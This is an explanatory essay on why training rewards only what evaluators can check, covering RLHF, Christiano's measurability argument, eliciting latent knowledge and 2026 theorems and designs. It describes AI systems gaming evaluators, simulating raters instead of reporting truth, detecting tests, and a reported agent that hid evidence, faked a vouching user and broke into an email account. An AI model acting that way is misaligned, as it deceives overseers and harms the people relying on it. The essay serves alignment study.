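# The gap between what an AI system can model and what its training signal rewards

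## Why checking, and not knowing, may be the limit

Research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, has long considered systems that understand the world better than the people who train them. Such a system might know which of two treatments will help a patient more, or which of two policies will make a city safer, when the people judging its advice do not. Some researchers doubt that this knowledge would make the system better at delivering health or safety. They argue that training can reward only what a person or a test can check, and that the system's extra knowledge does not by itself change what can be checked.

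The argument distinguishes what a system knows from how it behaves. Its world model is what it has learned about how things are and what follows from them, whether or not it ever expresses that knowledge. Its behaviour comes largely from the training signal, meaning the scores, labels or rewards that training uses to change what the system does. The evaluator is the source of that signal, and may be a person, another model, a test or a proof checker. A hard-to-measure good is something people want but the evaluator cannot reliably confirm is present when it gives the signal. Being well informed is one such good, and because feeling well informed is much easier to check, that feeling often serves as a proxy, or measurable stand-in.

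### Where the knowledge comes from, and where the behaviour comes from

A chatbot begins as a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. In pretraining, its developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through it. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log *p*(next fragment | text so far). Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the correct next fragment.

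Learning to predict text teaches a network a great deal. Predicting the last line of a worked calculation is easier for a network that can calculate. Predicting hospital case notes is easier for one that represents what diseases do, and predicting a patients' forum is easier for one that also represents what people wrongly believe about those diseases. A network that does well at both represents, to some degree, the truth, the errors, and who tends to make them. But pretraining does not push it to state the truth, so when given the opening of a quack's pamphlet, it continues in the same manner.

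Developers therefore train the network further on its behaviour. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Collecting human verdicts on millions of answers would be too expensive, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the verdicts by giving each answer a number *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), which is 50 per cent when the numbers are equal and about 88 per cent when A's is higher by 2. The first network then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the network more likely to produce answers like those that scored well, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. For some work, a mechanical check,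 such as running a program's tests, can replace the reward model.

The reward model is trained only on which answers people preferred. If the raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the confident wrong answer gets the higher *r*, and more ratings from the same people only make the reward model reproduce their mistake more precisely. The pretrained network may well represent both the right answer and the raters' bias toward confident answers, but no step in the procedure forces its knowledge and its rewards to agree.

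### Goals that trial and error can reach

The best-known statement of the worry is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF at OpenAI and now heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center, uses the example of a voter, Bob, and a candidate, Alice. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or can build a predictive model of Bob and use it to search for actions that lead him to vote for her. Both methods are powerful when success is quick and easy to see. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the kind of society he hopes for, has no such test and so has to understand what they are doing and why it would turn out well.

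Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way, and thanks Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, for sharpening the first.

| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know about the world |
| Raising the life satisfaction people report | Helping them to live good lives |
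| Lowering reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

People already find the left-hand column easier to pursue. Machine learning, Christiano argues, will widen the gap, because it can try a vast number of strategies and keep whatever moves the number. Part I of the essay follows this through a whole society. Police forces bring complaints down and raise the public's sense of security, and in time they do it by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors who want their profits to do some good end up among advisers who are expert at convincing them that it has. For a while people notice and patch the proxies. Then the patching becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people hand that over as well, to systems that again pursue something measurable. (Part II concerns a different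 danger, systems that come to seek influence.)

The 2019 essay describes reasoning "honed by trial-and-error". In the discussion under his *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out to Christiano that a system with a detailed understanding of the world doesn't need trial and error, since it understands what it is doing. Christiano agreed but said this didn't help, because it is people who rely on trial and error. They cannot see what a trained system is doing or why, so they choose among systems by results, and for some goals there are no results they can assess.

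### The argument in steps

Stripped of the story about society, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Capable AI systems will know things that their evaluators cannot check.
2. The training signal depends only on what the evaluators can check.
3. Training selects for behaviour that scores well on the signal.
4. So a system's better knowledge does not, by itself, secure a good that its evaluators cannot check.

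Let V(*a*) be the true value of an action *a*, and let *o*(*a*) be everything about the action that reaches the evaluator, such as the text of an answer and the results of any tests. By Premise 2, the score depends only on *o*(*a*). If two actions look the same to the evaluator, so that *o*(*a*) = *o*(*b*), they get the same score even if V(*a*) and V(*b*) are very different, and training can't steer the system towards the better one. The problem is worse when an action looks better than it is, because training then pushes the system towards that action if the system finds it. A system that knows more, including about the evaluator, will find more of these actions.

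This conclusion leaves open whether capable systems will do harm and whether they will deliver the hard-to-measure goods. If they do deliver those goods, something besides their knowledge must be responsible, such as a better evaluator or a fortunate habit carried over from training.

That second possibility is a real gap. During training, telling the truth and saying what the rater will like earn much the same score as long as the rater is competent, and a weak reading of premise 3 doesn't settle which of the two a system learns. Researchers call this a question of generalisation, meaning how behaviour that scored well on the training cases extends to new ones. A pessimistic forecast, rather than just the lack of a guarantee, requires a stronger reading of premise 3, in which the system will follow the score whenever score and truth differ.

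### Three plans and a mistaken evaluator

Suppose a system is asked to inform Bob about Alice, and Bob evaluates it by rating, out of ten, how well informed he feels. The system can give him a briefing on Alice's record that includes the awkward parts, a leaflet with the bare facts of her career, or a warm, fluent, one-sided pitch.

| Plan | True value | Bob's score | Weak system's forecast of Bob's score | Bob's score once corrected |
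|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Leaflet | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

A weak system and a strong one both pick the plan they expect Bob to score highest. The weak system wrongly expects him to give the pitch a 3, so it picks the briefing, which is worth 8. The strong system knows that the pitch is worth 2 but that Bob would give it a 9, so it picks the pitch. Bob gets a worse result from the system that knows more. The weak system did well by accident, because its mistake about Bob cancelled Bob's mistake about the pitch.

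If a friend corrects Bob by pointing out what the pitch omits, he would score it 2. The highest score available to the strong system is then the briefing's 7, so the system, which has not changed, picks the briefing and Bob gets his 8.

The damage comes from Bob's errors on two plans, the best one and the one the system chooses. The shortfall is the value of the best plan minus the value of the chosen plan, which is 8 − 2 = 6 in the uncorrected case. It equals the amount by which Bob underrates the best plan (8 − 7 = 1), plus the amount by which he overrates the chosen plan (9 − 2 = 7), minus the chosen plan's lead in his scores (9 − 7 = 2). That lead is never negative, because the system picks the plan with the highest score. So if Bob's score is never off by more than ε on any plan, the shortfall is at most 2ε, however strong the system is.

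Because the condition applies to "any plan", the guarantee depends on the evaluator's worst error rather than the average one, and a better search turns up more plans. Bob needs one correction when there are three plans, but with a million he has to be roughly right about every plan that might otherwise come out on top. He only has to get the order right at the top, which is often easier than measuring each plan's exact value. Any score below 7 for the pitch would have been enough, even though its true value is 2.

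The example also assumes that the strong system chooses by Bob's score, which is the point most in dispute. A system that cared about the true values would pick the briefing without any correction. During training, it would earn 7 while a system that chose by score would earn 9, so training would push it away from the briefing, but only if the pitch were ever tried.

### The hope that a wiser AI could do the measuring

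The opposing hope is that a capable AI system could make goods such as welfare and justice measurable. People felt heat long before they could measure it, and good thermometers owed a lot to a better understanding of heat. Welfare and justice may likewise be hard to measure mainly because people understand them badly. Surveys use a scale of nought to ten for life satisfaction because nobody is sure what would be better to ask. A system that had learned from medicine, economics, history, moral philosophy and a vast number of personal accounts might understand far better than any person what makes a life go well. It might distinguish someone who is content from someone who has stopped expecting anything. It might estimate unreported crime, or detect before any human critic did that a policy had begun to improve the crime statistics without making the streets safer. People could then use its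 judgments to train other systems. In Bob's case, the strong system already holds the right numbers, so it seems people could just ask it for them.

In the 2021 discussion, Ngo gave further reasons to think that such a system might answer honestly. People new to a job pick up subtle ideas from spoken instructions and a little feedback, then pursue those ideas, including the parts nobody can measure. Developers could train an AI to follow a very wide range of instructions, and it might keep following instructions when nobody can score the result. During training, humans also explain to the system what they want, while the reward can stay hidden from it. Because the system will be bad at deceiving people for most of training, Ngo expected its motives to form around human intentions before it had the skill to do otherwise.

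Some current models seem to support his view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, called most current language models pretty well aligned. He would probably choose what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want. This is an informed person's impression, not a measurement. People could still check much of the work these systems did, and Hubinger remained very worried about later ones.

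An AI system used to judge what is just has itself been trained, and people scored outputs like its verdicts during that training. If they rewarded the verdicts that convinced them, a strong system may well give a convincing verdict instead of the one its knowledge supports. Research on eliciting latent knowledge looks for a way to train systems to report honestly what they know, rather than predict what a human evaluator would conclude. Value learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour, text or feedback, is another approach to the same problem. Both programmes can grant that the system already has the relevant knowledge, but it is hard to make the system speak and act on it.

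Christiano made a similar reply to Ngo. He wrote that one natural way to generalise "follow the instructions" is "do what the person giving them would rate highly", and that a system that ignored the ratings would probably do worse in training. He thought it quite possible that habits learned on 100-day tasks would carry over to 10,000-day tasks, but "completely unclear" that they would carry over from measurable tasks to unmeasurable ones. Neither man had data that could settle the question. Christiano was fairly hopeful at the time. He thought methods for getting models to pursue unmeasured goals would most likely succeed, and described his essay as an account of what happens if they fail.

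They also disagreed over how far later checks could make up for a flawed training signal. Ngo observed that feedback for training has to be cheap because training uses so much of it. Feedback for deciding whether to release or withdraw a system can be slow and expensive; another participant suggested it could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per judgement. So people can check many more things after training than during it, and a system that has never trained against those checks will not have learned to game them.

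Christiano accepted the distinction but expected the gap to be small. He thought a training set of ten thousand past plans, each a year long, was realistic, and that developers would in any case adjust training until the resulting systems passed the later checks. He offered a generous version of the problem, in which training rewards what people think of a result after a week, release depends on what they think after a year, and what matters is what they would think after a century. Even then, he thought there was a significant probability that systems would satisfy people at one year but not later. After the exchange, Ngo remained unpersuaded on several points but was much more sympathetic to the argument, which he had previously taken to be about systems that do not understand what they are doing.

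### Early objections to the essay

At the end of 2019 a critic had already raised three objections to Part I, without claiming that any was decisive. One was that people try a new tool on everything, notice soon enough where it fails, and stop. The critic's example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for a large class of planning problems, and later used it to plan his own diet. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly.

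Readers replied that the essay concerns a world in which AI runs nearly the whole economy, a situation without historical precedent, and that Dantzig's computer only gave advice. A learning system that acts in the world makes subtler mistakes, and makes them before anyone has approved its plan. A simpler answer is that Dantzig could see at a glance that the vinegar was absurd, so he was in the position of Bob after the correction. His story is good evidence only that people catch failures they can see.

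The critic also asked for evidence, since companies had deployed a great deal of machine learning by 2019 and no slow catastrophe was in sight. The replies on this point were weaker. One cited the fairness of automated classifiers, which nobody can measure satisfactorily. Another cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that social media algorithms optimised for clicks push users towards extremes because extreme users are more predictable. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, said that the company had changed this some time before. Christiano did not rely on this example. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, he compared Facebook's news feed to a toaster, which "steers" the world towards more toast and would not become more dangerous by getting better at toasting.

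*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of predictive policing, in which departments with crime targets and tight budgets keep using algorithms that are biased against people of colour because no one measures fairness. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in a comment that this was a clear case, since the alternative might be more crime, higher costs and human bias. Shah's doubt was reasonable given the evidence from 2019 and 2020.

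The last of the three objections was that measurement is only one of several limits on machine learning, which raises the question of why it deserves more concern than a lack of data or a weak grasp of cause and effect. A country's annual economic output, for example, is easy to look up, but the series has a few hundred figures at most, far too few for deep learning. One respondent expected deep learning to overcome all of these limits eventually, and thought measurement was the most likely to remain. A better reason to single out measurement follows from the premises. A shortage of data or a weak grasp of causes limits what a system knows, and shrinks as systems improve, but a limit on what the evaluator can check does not shrink when the system learns more.

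Proxies also often serve well enough. Search engines are optimised for easily measured signals and still give people far better access to information than they had before. The argument allows for this, and when a proxy does go wrong, people can replace it, as Bob's friend did. Clarke's essay is mostly about why they might not. An organisation that drops a flawed measure may lose ground to rivals that keep it, and the people who profit from the measure will lobby for it. While the figures are still improving, reasonable people will disagree about whether anything is wrong. Later, society may depend on the systems too heavily to switch them off, or the systems may resist. Shah thought dependence and resistance were the most important of these reasons. These are conjectures about institutions, and the argument's premises don't depend on them, but they greatly affect how much harm a bad evaluator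 would do.

### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, returned to the subject in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto on three consecutive nights in November 2026. According to *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026), he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the series, described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". It gives models an incentive to score highly but does not teach them to help, and as models grow more complex they learn to game the grading.

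His example came from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete the challenge it had been set. When people got in its way, it hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user of the software and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent clearly used what it knew about people to get past a human check. But it was pursuing a definite challenge rather than a good that is hard to measure, and a single episode cannot show that the scoring in its training produced the behaviour. The episode supports the claim that capable systems can exploit evaluators, but gives little evidence of how often training makes them do so.

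Ngo argued for later checks because a system would have had no practice at gaming them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in the last lecture that systems can become aware they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. A system that can recognise a test and infer what the tester wants may not need practice.

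The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Christiano, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), on 16 November. In Patel's summary, better graders and fixes for reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers of the score wanted) will help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves. The three-plan example would also lead us to expect better graders and fixes to help for a while, since correcting the evaluator works for as long as somebody can do it. The hope that AI systems will find the solution resembles the hope that a wiser AI could measure justice, and it meets the same difficulty, because people may not be able to check whether a proposed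 method of control works.

Christiano's overall forecast has become considerably more pessimistic since 2021. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as putting the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That estimate reflects his views on the speed of progress as well as on grading, so it is poor evidence for any one premise.

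### What would count against each premise

Premise 1, that systems will know things their evaluators cannot check, would weaken if people could check those things with the right help. Experiments test this by giving a weak judge assistance, such as a debate between two models, and counting how often the judge correctly answers questions it could not have settled alone. A single good result would matter less than evidence that the judge keeps up as the models get stronger.

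To challenge premise 2, that the signal depends only on what evaluators can check, researchers would want a signal from another source. They might read it from a model's internal states or let the model's own judgement set the reward. Agreement between this signal and a competent evaluator would prove little. The signal has to be right where the evaluator is wrong, and the experimenters need independent access to the truth to tell whether it is.

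Evidence about generalisation could weaken premise 3, that training selects for the signal. A strong system might train on a weaker supervisor's mistaken labels and still do what the supervisor intended. Random mistakes make this too easy, because they tend to average out. Bob's case is the hard test, because the evaluator errs in a consistent direction and the system is capable enough to predict the error. To pass, the system would have to hand over the briefing anyway.

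Deployed systems can test the conclusion directly. The missing guarantee would matter less in practice if models trained with imperfect graders became more honest and useful as they grew more capable, judged by standards not used in their training. It would matter a great deal if models gamed their rewards more as they grew more capable, and stopped only where someone had repaired the grader.

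## Theory: training honest answers to questions nobody can check

Bob could have corrected his scores if the strong system had told him the true value of each plan. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether any training method would reliably make a system report what it knows about things people cannot observe. Researchers now call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

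### The diamond and the camera

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its owners can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so they build an AI system to operate it.

A network called the predictor takes the latest camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and learns to predict the footage that would follow. As with pretraining on text, nobody has to grade the predictions. People then watch predicted videos and judge how good each outcome looks, and a second network learns to imitate their judgements. A planner searches a vast number of action sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted video scores highest.

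Here *o*(*a*), everything about a plan that reaches the evaluator, is the video, while V(*a*) depends on whether the diamond is actually safe. One plan stops the thief, and another lets the thief take the diamond but hangs a photograph of the room in front of the camera. The predicted videos look the same, so both plans get the same score. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because the planner would then search for plans that defeat the new cameras too, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

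Another way to catch the photograph is to look inside the predictor. To forecast correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to represent the photograph somewhere in its internal computation, even though the video never reveals it. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a further part of the network that reads this computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If the reporter answered honestly, the judges could mark down the photograph plan without understanding how it worked.

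To train the reporter, the owners need questions whose answers they know. They can let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough to be obvious, and ask only questions that people can answer confidently. They then have to hope that honesty on these questions carries over to questions nobody can check.

### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues explore what this training might produce by supposing that the predictor is a Bayesian network, a set of variables that each depend on a few others with definite probabilities. Given the footage and the actions, it computes how likely everything else is, including where the diamond went, and then derives the future video. They suppose that people have their own network, with variables such as "the diamond is in the vault". Real networks are much messier, but a training method that fails in this simple case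 can hardly count as safe in general.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the relevant variables in the predictor's web and converts them into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the points that contain diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". Another possible reporter, the human simulator, uses only the predicted video and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer.

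| What happens | What a viewer would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond is there | There | There |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief puts up a photograph between two camera frames, then takes the diamond | Diamond is there | Gone | There |

The training set can contain cases like the first two rows, because people can label them correctly. The reporters give the same answers on those cases, so their loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce, is also the same. The loss therefore doesn't favour the direct translator.

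A single labelling error can make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get one wrong because it involves a mirror trick that fools everyone. The direct translator answers that case correctly, which counts as an error, while the human simulator reproduces the mistake and has no errors. A procedure that finds the lowest loss will therefore find the simulator. This happens only if the mistake is predictable. If the labeller had pressed the wrong key, neither reporter could have predicted it, so neither would gain an advantage.

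Christiano and colleagues thought such errors were manageable. Training could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another answer is clearly better. A critic model could show labellers how they might have been fooled, so that they could drop the doubtful cases. If 10,000 examples were enough to learn the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. So for most of the report they assumed perfect labels and concentrated on the tie.

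### Attempts to break the tie

They test ideas through a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for a coherent situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. They chose this strict standard because a training method that works on current systems might fail suddenly on more capable ones, with little time to find another. A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it would.

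The builder could get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of, and the operator exploits one that the viewer doesn't think of. The viewer will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the viewer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. The breaker responds with a reporter that computes what a very thorough person would conclude after checking all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches every label the operator can supply, but it still fails when the planner finds an attack that depends on physics nobody knows.

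The builder can also leave the data alone and penalise complicated reporters. This may favour a translator over a human simulator when the predictor is small, because a translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the two webs, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human thinking doesn't, so for a large enough predictor the simulator becomes the simpler of the two. The penalty is therefore least effective for the most capable systems, which are the ones it was meant for. Christiano and colleagues thought penalising computation time was more promising, because a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while a simulator has to work through the human model afresh. They found situations in which this fails too, but could not rule out a training set that would make it work.

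The Alignment Research Center then invited outsiders to take the builder's role. The contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to the center's *ELK prize results*. One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. If two situations produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, the human simulator must give the same answer for both, while the direct translator distinguishes them.

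However, a reporter can vary its answers at random. It can list the situations that a viewer would consider possible given the video, then pick one using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. Its answers then vary a great deal but carry no information about the diamond.

Many entrants therefore proposed to reward useful variation. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would earn more when the second AI did well. This defeats naive randomness, but the reporter could still encode information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions nobody can check. Fixed phrasing and consistency checks block the simplest ways of doing this. To defeat the improved proposals, the Alignment Research Center had to assume that a reporter could easily encode messages in details that the video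 leaves open, which it described as a substantive extra assumption. It gave prizes to the proposals that made this assumption necessary.

The counterexamples had become less natural by then, which is some reason for hope. When the original report came out, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

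### When the system has no concept of a diamond

The builder also proposes improving people's understanding of the world. Ordinary science might never catch up with what a network learns from data, even with AI assistants to speed it up. So the builder searches directly for the change to people's understanding that would let them predict the videos best. People who adopted the change could then label cases that would have fooled them before.

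This faces a problem that Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch. The model of the world that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. It might represent only atoms, or patterns that people have no names for. Someone who adopted it could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to say where the diamond is.

Mismatch also makes the direct translator harder to learn, because translating the predictor's variables into human words takes more steps, while the human simulator still needs only the video and a model of people. Researchers had already found some internal structures they recognised in the large language models of 2021, and many they did not. How bad the problem gets depends on which concepts capable systems learn. Some researchers expect these to be much the same as people's, a hypothesis they call natural abstractions. If so,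 the worst mismatches would not arise.

### From plain facts to a good future

Christiano and colleagues argue that plain facts, such as where a diamond is, could be enough to define an acceptable objective for a powerful AI, even though they seem far removed from questions such as whether a society is just. They restrict ELK to narrow questions, which people already understand and which would have a clear answer for anyone who could see what was going on, such as whether the man on camera is the same man as yesterday or a double.

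Their proposal uses such questions to choose whom to trust. Suppose an AI is comparing many possible futures for a woman who does not know what her ideal future would be. She considers only the versions of herself that might exist the next day, and asks factual questions about each, such as whether that version has eaten and whether anyone has hurt her. She picks the one she would most like to make the decision. That later self picks a still later one in the same way, and the AI predicts each choice. After many steps, the person at the end of the chain has had time to learn and reflect, and the AI takes the action she would favour.

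People judge whether outcomes in the distant future are good, and the AI only supplies the facts that let each of them choose a successor sensibly. This is how ELK could help with hard-to-measure goods. The proposal assumes that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is fairly easy, that the AI can mostly wait while they make up their minds, and that people who reflect in safety will reach conclusions worth acting on. Christiano and colleagues point out that people already depend on that last assumption whenever they make choices that shape who they become.

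Subtle manipulation is a harder problem. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a brilliant marketer's ten-second advertisement and, five years later, decides to devote himself to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong on any single day, and asking narrow questions wouldn't reveal the cause. They tentatively suggest comparing many futures that would have looked equally good to him in advance. In almost all of them he has no special interest in paperclips, so the one where he does should count for little. They expected a formal version to be complicated, and it would require the AI to describe what would have happened in situations that never arose.

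That limit applies to the first pair in Christiano's 2019 list, persuading someone and helping them find out what is true. Bob would have learned from honest answers to narrow questions that the pitch left out part of Alice's record. But he might not have learned from them that the facts in a complete and accurate briefing were arranged in the order most likely to win his vote.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

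Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the argument about the two reporters. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some of the variables are decisions and some are utilities, the quantities that training rewards. A variable is observable to a decision-maker if an arrow runs from it directly into their decision, and latent to them otherwise. The training reward may depend only on variables that the developers can observe, which restates premise 2 of the argument.

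In one example, an agent reads some code and answers whether it is correct. The agent's answer is D, the truth is Y, and a human engineer's verdict is E. The reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The engineer can see whether ordinary code works, but adversarial code hides a subtle fault, so Y is latent for the engineer, who may approve code that fails.

Friedl and colleagues separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if it is the agent's own best guess, so that for everything *x* the agent sees, and for every alternative answer *z*,

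P_agent(Y = D | *x*) ≥ P_agent(Y = *z* | *x*).

An honest statement can be false. For example, a football referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong. Developers can reward truthfulness wherever they can check the truth. Honesty depends on what an agent believes, which developers usually cannot see, so they cannot reward it directly.

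By Theorem 4.1, this difference disappears for sufficiently capable agents if what the agent sees is enough to determine Y. Above some level of capability, the agent's best guess is always right, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's co-authors, that an agent which acts optimally however its environment shifts must have learned an accurate causal model of that environment.

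Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, for some *x* that the agent sees, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth:

argmax P(E = *y* | *x*) ≠ argmax P(Y = *y* | *x*).

In that case every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it answers with the evaluator's likely verdict. "Robustly capable" means that the agent earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration. Suppose the engineer misses a certain kind of bug nine times in ten. The agent spots the bug, but "incorrect" earns it only 0.1 on average and "correct" earns 0.9, so the best policy is to approve code with that bug. If the engineer instead mislabels one snippet in ten at random, "incorrect" earns 0.9 on average and the honest answer is still best.

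This result supports the strong reading of premise 3, that a system follows the score where score and truth differ, but only for perfectly optimal systems. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and if learnable mistakes affect three snippets in a million, an honest agent loses almost no score by getting those three "wrong". The theorem shows which way training pushes, but experiments are needed to measure how far strong models actually copy their supervisors' errors.

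Theorem 5.2 assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes on the training distributions *S*, the kinds of code the agent meets in training, but does make mistakes on some distribution σ outside *S*, such as the adversarial code. Two goals then fit the training equally well, one that rewards the best guess about Y and one that rewards agreement with E. They recommend the same answers throughout *S* but different answers on σ. An agent that pursues agreement with E everywhere scores perfectly in training and then approves adversarial code. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents on *S*, it may produce this agent instead of an honest one.

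The conclusion depends heavily on the word "may". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If any agent with full marks might emerge, and an evaluation simulator is one such agent, it follows almost immediately that a simulator might emerge. The theorem doesn't give the probability of that outcome in any particular training run, and an honest agent might emerge too. Friedl and colleagues therefore prove only that, under indifference, honesty can't be guaranteed. This confirms the argument's modest conclusion that better knowledge does not by itself secure a good nobody can check.

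The abstract states the result more broadly, as a limit on every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. But a strategy that rewards only behaviour need not be indifferent, because neural networks learn some patterns far more readily than others that fit the same data, and developers may come to know which ones. If developers had good reason to believe that networks learn honest answering more readily than the alternatives, Theorem 5.2 would no longer apply.

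### Ways around the theorem

Several other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. The agent and the world share one set of variables, and every question refers to exactly one of them, so ontology mismatch cannot occur. The evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because it lacks information. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. Relaxing the assumptions about the shared variables and the evaluator's model would probably make honesty harder to train.

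Indifference is different, because giving it up helps the developers. They could replace it with a preference for simpler or faster reporters, provided that the honest reporter is in fact simpler or faster. Christiano and colleagues showed that this need not be true in the worst case, but a developer training one particular system needs it to be true only for that system.

Developers could also examine how a network computes its answers. The formal model leaves this out, because it treats an agent only as a map from situations to policies. Two networks that give the same answers on ordinary code may compute them differently, one from what the code actually does and the other from what an engineer would notice. Reading their internal states, for instance with a probe (a small model trained on a network's activations), might distinguish them before either is given adversarial code.

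A third way is to improve the evaluator, because Theorem 5.2 applies only if the evaluator is wrong in some situation. If tools and assistants let the engineer correctly judge every kind of code the agent will ever meet, an evaluation simulator gives true answers, and it does not matter that it chooses them to match the evaluation. In the same way, Bob's strong system chose the briefing once his friend had corrected him.

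### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is pursuing a more radical alternative at LawZero, the non-profit he founded. He wants to train a system to predict what is true, without ever rewarding it for pleasing an evaluator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the design, called Scientist AI.

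Scientist AI first changes the training data. An ordinary language model trains on the sentence "this code is correct" as text to continue. Scientist AI would train on a record that a named engineer wrote, on a certain date, that the code was correct. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements enter as plain facts. The system then estimates the probability Q(*y* | *x*) that a statement *y* is true given *x*. Its target is the Bayesian posterior P₀(*y* | *x*, *D*), obtained by updating a broad prior P₀, for example one that favours short causal explanations, on the whole dataset *D*.

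Whenever a record shows someone asserting a claim, the system must consider during training that the claim's truth may explain the assertion. It thereby learns to assign probabilities to claims that nobody has labelled. A user can then ask whether a piece of code works, and the system answers that separately from the question of what an engineer would say about the code.

Friedl and colleagues wrote that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI, referring to the 2025 version of the design. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both 2026 papers. Whether the results do apply depends on the theorem.

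Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply to Scientist AI, because it needs a reward for agreeing with the engineer and Scientist AI has none. If the engineer keeps approving code with a certain bug, Scientist AI treats each approval as an event to explain, and a good explanation is that the engineer tends to miss this bug. The engineer's mistakes should be easier to discount the more predictable they are.

The reasoning behind Theorem 5.2 is harder to avoid. The system has to learn what "this code is correct" means, and it could learn either that the code works or that a competent engineer would conclude that it works. Both readings fit most of the recorded facts, and the second predicts what engineers write at least as directly as the first. Test results that surprised everyone would help distinguish them, but those results also fit a reading like the SmartVault's thorough viewer, in which the statement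 means whatever an engineer would conclude after seeing the results.

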